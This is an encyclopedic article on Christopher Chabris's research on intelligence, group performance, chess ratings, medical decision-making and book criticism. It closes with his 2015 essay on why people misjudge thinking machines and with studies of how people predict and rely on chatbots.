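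That forecast was a little high. In 2018 a study of 1.1 million people, led by James Lee, produced a score that explained 11 to 13 percent of the variation in education, and a 2022 study of three million raised this to 12 to 16 percent. But the 2022 study found that a person's score predicts education only about half as strongly once the parents' scores are taken into account. Much of its predictive power therefore comes from differences between families, including their circumstances, rather than directly from the person's own genes.

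In *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026) combined data on 490,700 people and identified 620 common variants associated with intelligence. Many of these people had never taken the fluid intelligence test, so the researchers estimated their scores from 82 other variables, and these estimates probably partly reflect social background. They also linked 26 genes to intelligence through rare, damaging variants. Earlier work had found that such variants can lower scores by between a quarter of a standard deviation and a full standard deviation. The Fourth Law still holds because so few people carry them. A variant that lowers scores by a full standard deviation in one person in 50,000 explains only about 0.002 percent of the variation in the population.

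### Collective intelligence

Chabris also helped look for a counterpart of *g* in groups. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five for *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed text together. Each group then played checkers against a computer.

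The groups' scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.28. Woolley and colleagues used factor analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that captured as much of the variation as possible. This first factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43 percent of the variation, and the next accounted for 18 percent. For *k* tasks with an average correlation *r*, the first factor's share is roughly (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, which gives 42 percent for five tasks at 0.28. The same formula gives 20 percent for five unrelated tasks, so 43 percent is less impressive than it sounds. When the researchers counted only variation that the tasks shared, the first factor's figure was 31 percent.

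A group's *c* score correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. A second study, which had 152 groups and ended with an architectural design task, gave similar results. The table shows what correlated with a high *c*.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average individual intelligence | 0.15 |
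| Highest individual intelligence | 0.19 |

In the test of social sensitivity, people judged what someone was thinking or feeling from a photograph of the person's eyes. Women scored higher, which seemed to explain most of the advantage of groups with more women. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

The contrast with individual intelligence is weaker than it first appears. In the first study, members' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.18 with the checkers result, which was not significant. But with 40 groups, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.47, a range that includes the 0.28 found in earlier meta-analyses of group performance.

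Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reexamined six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that some groups had barely tried. Even a few such groups would make scores on different tasks correlate, because they would do badly at everything. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation and that Crede and Howardson had misread how strongly the tasks related to the factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta had meanwhile concluded from their own experiments that members' IQs accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups.

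Two reviews in 2021 reached different conclusions. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together predicted it best, followed by members' skills and then the group's composition. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed.

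The larger review can't settle the matter because it included only the team's own studies, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams*. Two factors fitted the data from their own experiment better than one, but its 29 groups were too few to settle the matter. Groups that do well on some of Woolley's tasks tend to do well on the others, but it is still unclear whether this amounts to a general ability separate from how clever the members are.

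### Men's and women's chess ratings

In 2006 only about 1 percent of chess grandmasters were women. To find out why, Chabris and the statistician Mark Glickman analyzed 13 years of ratings for more than 250,000 tournament players. Men had higher ratings on average, but their ratings did not vary more than women's. This finding did not support a popular theory that men vary more in ability, which would put more of them at both extremes. Matched boys and girls improved at the same rate and were equally likely to quit.

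More boys than girls took up competitive chess, and the boys began with higher ratings. But in places where at least half of the new young players were girls, the girls' first ratings were no lower than the boys'. Chabris and Glickman concluded that the larger number of boys entering at the lowest levels could explain why more men than women reach the top.

A difference in participation can by itself produce a large gap between the best men and the best women. If men and women were equally good but 16 men played for every woman, the best of 1,600 men would typically be about 3.4 standard deviations above average and the best of 100 women about 2.5. Merim Bilalić, Fernand Gobet and two colleagues applied this reasoning in 2009 to German ratings, where the ratio was about 16 to 1. They calculated that participation explained 96 percent of the gap between the 100 best men and the 100 best women.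 Michael Knapp corrected their method in 2010 and lowered the figure to about two thirds. Glickman and Chabris had warned in an unpublished 2009 paper that comparing the best members of two groups is a poor way to detect differences between the groups.

Participation therefore seems to account for much of the gap, but the 2006 study does not explain why fewer girls start playing or why they start with lower ratings. Chabris and Glickman considered discrimination an unlikely cause because ratings depend only on results. That rules out biased judging, but not discouragement that keeps girls from entering tournaments or getting good coaching. The evidence from places with many girls is suggestive, but those places may also differ in other ways, such as the quality of their school chess programs.

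### Experiments and medical decisions at Geisinger

The Behavioral Insights Team that Chabris co-directs at Geisinger uses research on decision-making to change how the health system communicates with patients and staff, then tests whether the changes work. In one trial, published in 2021, Katherine Milkman and many colleagues, including Chabris, sent different text messages to about 47,000 patients of Geisinger and Penn Medicine before doctor's appointments. The messages raised flu vaccination rates by about 5 percent on average. The most effective message told patients that a flu shot was reserved for them.

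Such trials depend on people accepting them. In 2019 Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist who runs a laboratory with Chabris at Geisinger, published 16 studies with him and five others on attitudes to experiments. In one scenario a hospital director wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. One group read that the director printed the steps on doctors' badges, another that he hung them on posters, and a third that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which worked better. People generally approved of either policy but rated the experiment as less appropriate, even though nobody knew which policy was better. The same pattern appeared in several other areas, including vehicle design and efforts to reduce poverty.

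Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that averaging people's ratings could produce this result without anyone disliking experiments. Suppose one person rates badges 5 and posters 1, while another does the reverse. Each policy averages 3. If both people judge an experiment by the option they like less, the experiment averages 1. In their studies of experiments by companies, people did not rate an experiment below its least acceptable option.

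To answer this, Patrick Heck, Chabris, Meyer and Duncan Watts had the same people rate both policies and the experiment. A substantial share rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less, which averaging can't explain. Researchers still dispute how common this aversion is, and Nina Mazar and two colleagues reported in 2023 that it did not seem to generalize.

Chabris's work at Geisinger also covers doctors' own reasoning. In a well-known 1978 study, researchers told 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, then asked how likely it was that someone who tested positive had the disease. The most common answer was 95 percent. The correct answer is about 2 percent, because testing 1,000 people will produce about 50 false positives and find only one real case. Ignoring how rare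 the disease is is called base-rate neglect, and trusting a significant result from a small study of an unlikely gene is the same mistake. *The Effect of On-the-Job Experience on Base-Rate Neglect*, a 2025 paper in *Management Science* that Chabris co-wrote, examined how working experience affects this error in medical professionals. Practicing clinicians see how often each disease turns up, which might help them avoid the error, but they don't always learn which of their positive tests were wrong.

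### Reviews and columns

Chabris has also reviewed more than a dozen popular books on psychology and the brain, mostly for *The Wall Street Journal*. In *The New York Times* in May 2012, he criticized *Imagine*, a bestseller on creativity by the journalist Jonah Lehrer, for elementary scientific errors and a poor grasp of scientific reasoning. Lehrer replied on *Wired*'s website, and Chabris posted a rebuttal. That summer the journalist Michael Moynihan showed that Lehrer had invented quotations from Bob Dylan, and the publisher withdrew the book. Chabris had not accused Lehrer of fabrication, so the scandal doesn't settle their argument about the science.

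A year later he reviewed Malcolm Gladwell's *David and Goliath*, which argues that disadvantages can become strengths. Gladwell cited an experiment in which 40 Princeton students did better on three tricky arithmetic problems when the print was hard to read. Chabris objected that Gladwell had left out a larger study that failed to find the effect. In 2015 a team led by Andrew Meyer pooled data from more than 7,000 people and found no benefit from hard-to-read print.

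Gladwell answered in *Slate* that writing about social science does not need the precision of academic work and that storytelling has a place. Chabris complained that readers take the stories as evidence for general rules about how people succeed. He turned out to be right about the hard-to-read print.

In *The Triple Package* (2014), the law professors Amy Chua and Jed Rubenfeld attributed exceptional achievement to a combination of impulse control, personal insecurity and belief in the superiority of one's own group. Joshua Hart and Chabris tested this theory by measuring the three traits, along with income, education and awards, in two samples totaling 1,258 people. A person's cognitive ability and their parents' education predicted success, and impulse control seemed to help a little, but the combination of all three traits had no special effect.

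For three years until July 2017, Chabris also wrote a monthly column on games, "Game On", for *The Wall Street Journal*. The last installment was about card games.

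## The 2015 essay on why people misjudge thinking machines

Each year from 1998 to 2018, the website Edge.org put one broad question to scientists and writers and published their answers. In 2015 it asked, "What do you think about machines that think?" MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, reported in its post *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* that nearly 200 people answered. The prompt mentioned the possibility that machines more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. In his short reply, *Why Is It Hard To Think About Thinking Machines?* (2015), Chabris, then at Union College, instead asked why people have so much trouble thinking clearly about machines that think.

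### The argument

Chabris argues that thinking doesn't have to follow human patterns to count as thinking, although films and novels often give thinking machines human bodies and thoughts. Chess computers beat people by working in an entirely different way, and programs can produce useful translations without deep knowledge of grammar. He made much the same point about "computer-style thinking" in his 1996 article on Deep Blue.

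Humans have a "theory of mind", the ability to represent and reason about what others know, believe, want and feel. By the time they start school, children can keep track of what different people know about the same facts, which they need to do to lie. Adults use this ability to negotiate and work together. But Chabris thinks it works poorly with more than a couple of levels of belief (such as what John thinks Mary knows about Josephine's feelings). People also apply it when there is no mind to understand, such as when they see love and betrayal in shapes moving on a screen.

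Chabris suggests that people have no "Theory of Machine" to match their theory of mind. This would ignore intentions and emotions and predict what a machine will do from its inputs, parts and outputs. Without it, people find it difficult and unpleasant to work out even which way the last of a few interlocking gears will turn, and algorithms are just as alien to them. They therefore fall back on general reasoning, which is constrained by limited attention and working memory, and on theory of mind. They imagine machines as human minds, "perhaps reduced or amplified in capacity, but essentially the same". People can learn a better way to understand machines by studying engineering or computer science, but this takes years. Chabris hopes that children might one day learn to understand machines as easily as they now learn to read, since reading also began as a new use of existing faculties.

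Other contributors disagreed about what counts as thinking. In *Is There Something Uncanny About Machines That Can Think?* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo recalled that she had also argued against reserving the word for "thinking like adult humans". The physicist Haim Harari held in *Thinking about People Who Think like Machines* (2015) that "machines that think" really means machines that think like people. He accepted that machines already process things and make choices, so the dispute is mostly about the word "thinking".

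Chabris's chess example is now dated. The best programs judge positions with neural networks, an approach that AlphaZero made famous in 2017, and researchers have since found many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. "Entirely different" is therefore too strong, although these programs still search far more positions than any person could.

### Minds in moving shapes

The classic study of moving shapes is Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made a film of about two and a half minutes by photographing cardboard cutouts and moving them a little between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large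 triangle "he" at one point. The others saw living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story.

A second group of 36 participants, told to treat the shapes as people, described them in closely similar ways. All but one described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive" or "bully", and half saw two men fighting over a woman.

Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements in this film into a fight, a chase and an escape, and viewers recovered much of that plot, so Chabris isn't quite right that such stories "exist entirely in the mind of the viewer". A third group of 44 saw the film backward. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. This is better evidence that people see minds where nobody has staged a story, though Heider and Simmel encouraged it by asking what kind of person each shape was.

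The stories also do not prove that viewers forgot they were watching shapes. Heider and Simmel used the same language in their own summary, because a geometrical description "would be too complicated and too difficult to understand".

Chabris later did research of this kind himself. For *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* (2020), he, Adrianna Ratajska and Matt Brown made 32 new colored videos, each designed to show a social plot, and tested them on 66 people. He and several colleagues also used animated shapes in a test of social intelligence, which makes sense only if people can be right or wrong about what the shapes are doing.

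How many levels of belief people can follow depends on the test. Peter Kinderman and two colleagues found in 1998 that people followed stories well up to four levels and made many more errors at the fifth. In 2015 Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues found that people could manage seven.

### Gears and chess moves

Gears are easier to understand than Chabris suggests. Simulating them mentally is laborious, as he says, but people can soon find a rule to use instead. Neighboring gears turn in opposite directions, so the last gear in a row turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd. The relative speed of the first and last gears depends only on how many teeth those two have. In 1996, Daniel Schwartz and John Black gave people a series of gear problems. People began by imagining the gears turning, often moving their hands too, and after a few problems many had worked out the odd–even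 rule.

A simple chess program shows what a Theory of Machine could add. Suppose the program looks four half-moves ahead (two turns for each side) and then counts material, with a pawn worth 1 point and a bishop 3. Its bishop cannot escape, and the opponent needs one move to attack it and another to take it. The program can use the bishop to capture a pawn before the bishop is taken, which leaves the program 2 points down. Or it can push a pawn to attack the opponent's queen, but the queen will take that pawn.

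Someone who treats the program as a person expects the bishop to capture the pawn, because a sensible player would accept that the bishop is lost and get something for it. Someone who knows how the program works predicts the pawn push. Once the queen has taken the pawn, only two half-moves of the search remain, so the search stops before the opponent can win the bishop. The program therefore scores the push as a loss of 1 point and chooses it over a loss of 2. But the bishop is still lost, and the program's best next move is to trade it for a pawn, which leaves the program 3 points down. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and serious programs reduce it by searching further when a capture is pending.

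Deep Blue's developers found that nobody can follow a real program's search by hand, though a person can follow a search of four half-moves.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had drawn a different lesson from chess computers in 1971. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) summarize his three ways of explaining behavior. The physical stance explains it by causes and mechanisms, the design stance by what something is for, and the intentional stance by beliefs and goals. Dennett argued that the intentional stance is the only practical way to predict what a good chess computer will do. A person using it assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, finds the best move, and expects the computer to play it.

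Dennett's method of predicting a program's moves from its goals works well for strong programs. If only one move saves the queen, the program will play it, and an observer can predict this without knowing the code. But Dennett's method assumes only a rational player, while the habit Chabris criticizes also brings in human psychology, such as fatigue or fear of losing. An observer can predict a program's good moves from its goals, but knowing how it searches helps to predict its blunders. A Theory of Machine that ignored intentions altogether would give up the method that is more useful in most positions.

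### Predicting chatbots

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a harder case for Chabris's proposal. They generate text piece by piece, using billions of numbers that training has adjusted to fit human writing. A user can learn almost nothing about the next answer from those numbers. But the people who wrote the training text had intentions, so a user can often predict an answer by asking what a person would say. A user relying on a capacity that ignored intentions could not do this.

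The guide can also fail badly. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), He, Shorrer and Xia had 300 Americans make nine economic decisions and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. The researchers paid a bonus for predictions close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the averages for four of the decisions.

| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction | GPT-4o's choice |
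|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35 percent chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (percent) | 57 | 51 | 10 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the group's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

On a scale from 0, where the average prediction matched people's own choices, to 1, where it matched GPT-4o's, the nine decisions scored between 0.08 and 0.20. People also expected the model to share their personal tastes. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. Memory of their earlier answers can't fully explain this, because the pattern also appeared in a decision they had not made themselves. People with more experience of AI did not make more accurate predictions.

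Another 300 people predicted other people's choices instead of the chatbot's. They projected their own tastes about as strongly but were much more accurate. This fits Chabris's argument that theory of mind helps us predict people but misleads us about machines. However, the chatbot was instructed to act for a human user, which is a reason to expect human choices, and people who had no idea what it would choose may have started from their own choices. GPT-4o also had to answer without reasoning first, and newer models may behave differently.

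Such mistakes matter when people let AI decide for them. He and colleagues built a model in which the loss grows with the square of the gap between what the AI does and what the user wants. Users who see only 15 percent of the gap expect about 2 percent of the loss, so they hand over too many decisions. Improving a badly matched AI can even leave these users worse off, if the improvement leads them to rely on it when their own default choice is still better.

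People also misjudge what language models can do. Chabris and his colleagues describe a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and others in which people saw how an agent did on one task and guessed how it would do on another. They guessed well when the agent was human and poorly when it was a language model. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. That is a reasonable expectation about people, since general intelligence means their abilities tend to be correlated.

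A more recent experiment gives less support to the idea that people hold AI to a human standard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested the hypothesis that errors on easy tasks would discourage people more than errors on hard ones, partly because easy-task errors make a tool seem less predictable. People used the tool less after seeing more errors, but task difficulty made no significant difference.

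### What people believe about chatbots

When researchers ask directly, people do not describe chatbots as human. Chen and colleagues had 470 Americans rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, averaged 4.6. Those the researchers called emotional, including intentions and self-awareness, averaged 1.8, and bodily capacities averaged 1.1. A mind that reasons fairly well but has almost no intentions or feelings is hardly "essentially the same" as a human one. People can apparently deny that a chatbot has human intentions and still expect it to choose as a human would.

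These beliefs also change easily. A video less than five minutes long that presented language models as companions raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each.

Most participants in a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious, as *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) notes. But *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes believing a claim from only endorsing it verbally. It is similarly unclear whether the people who told stories about triangles believed them.

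*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research in which users commonly made the opposite mistake, expecting an AI assistant to follow rigid rules, like a decision tree or a database lookup. These users had intuitions about machines, but ones suited to older software.

### Jennifer Logg's "theory of machine"

The phrase "theory of machine" has spread through research on algorithms, apparently without Chabris's influence. Jennifer Logg used it in the title of a 2017 working paper. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore used it for people's beliefs about how algorithmic and human judgment differ in their input, process and output. They cited Dennett but not Chabris. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an overview of chatbot research in In-Mind, also credits Logg and does not cite Chabris. Chabris uses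 the term for an ability people lack, while Logg uses it for a set of beliefs they already have.

In one of the 2019 experiments, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after getting advice. Everyone got the same figure, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. People moved 45 percent of the way toward it when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 percent when they thought it came from other people. But trusting an algorithm more is different from knowing when it will go wrong, which is the ability Chabris had in mind.

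### Learning to understand machines

Brain research supports Chabris's comparison with reading. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues compared literate and illiterate adults and found that learning to read changes how the visual cortex responds, even in people who learn as adults. But writing gives learners a stable code for a language they already speak, whereas AI systems differ from one another and change every few months, so intuitions about one may not apply to the next.

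Explaining how language models work may help a little. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, 604 people answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model that gave some self-contradictory answers. People who had first watched a video about how such models generate text agreed with those answers 57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for all participants. The video did not reduce their overall reliance on the model.

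After Magnus Carlsen became world champion in 2013, Chabris and David Goodman argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that chess computers had raised the level of human play. In a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, they described grandmasters using computers to test openings and find new ideas, and commentators using them to check their own judgment. Players can benefit from studying a program's moves even if they can't predict those moves from its code.

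In the Edge essay, Chabris takes no position on the risks of AI, how to align or regulate it, or whether machines are conscious. In *Con science*, a Salon interview about *Nobody's Fool*, Williams (2023) asked about AI and deepfakes, and only Simons answered. He said that AI makes it harder to tell what is real and recommended a family passcode to guard against callers who imitate a relative's voice.
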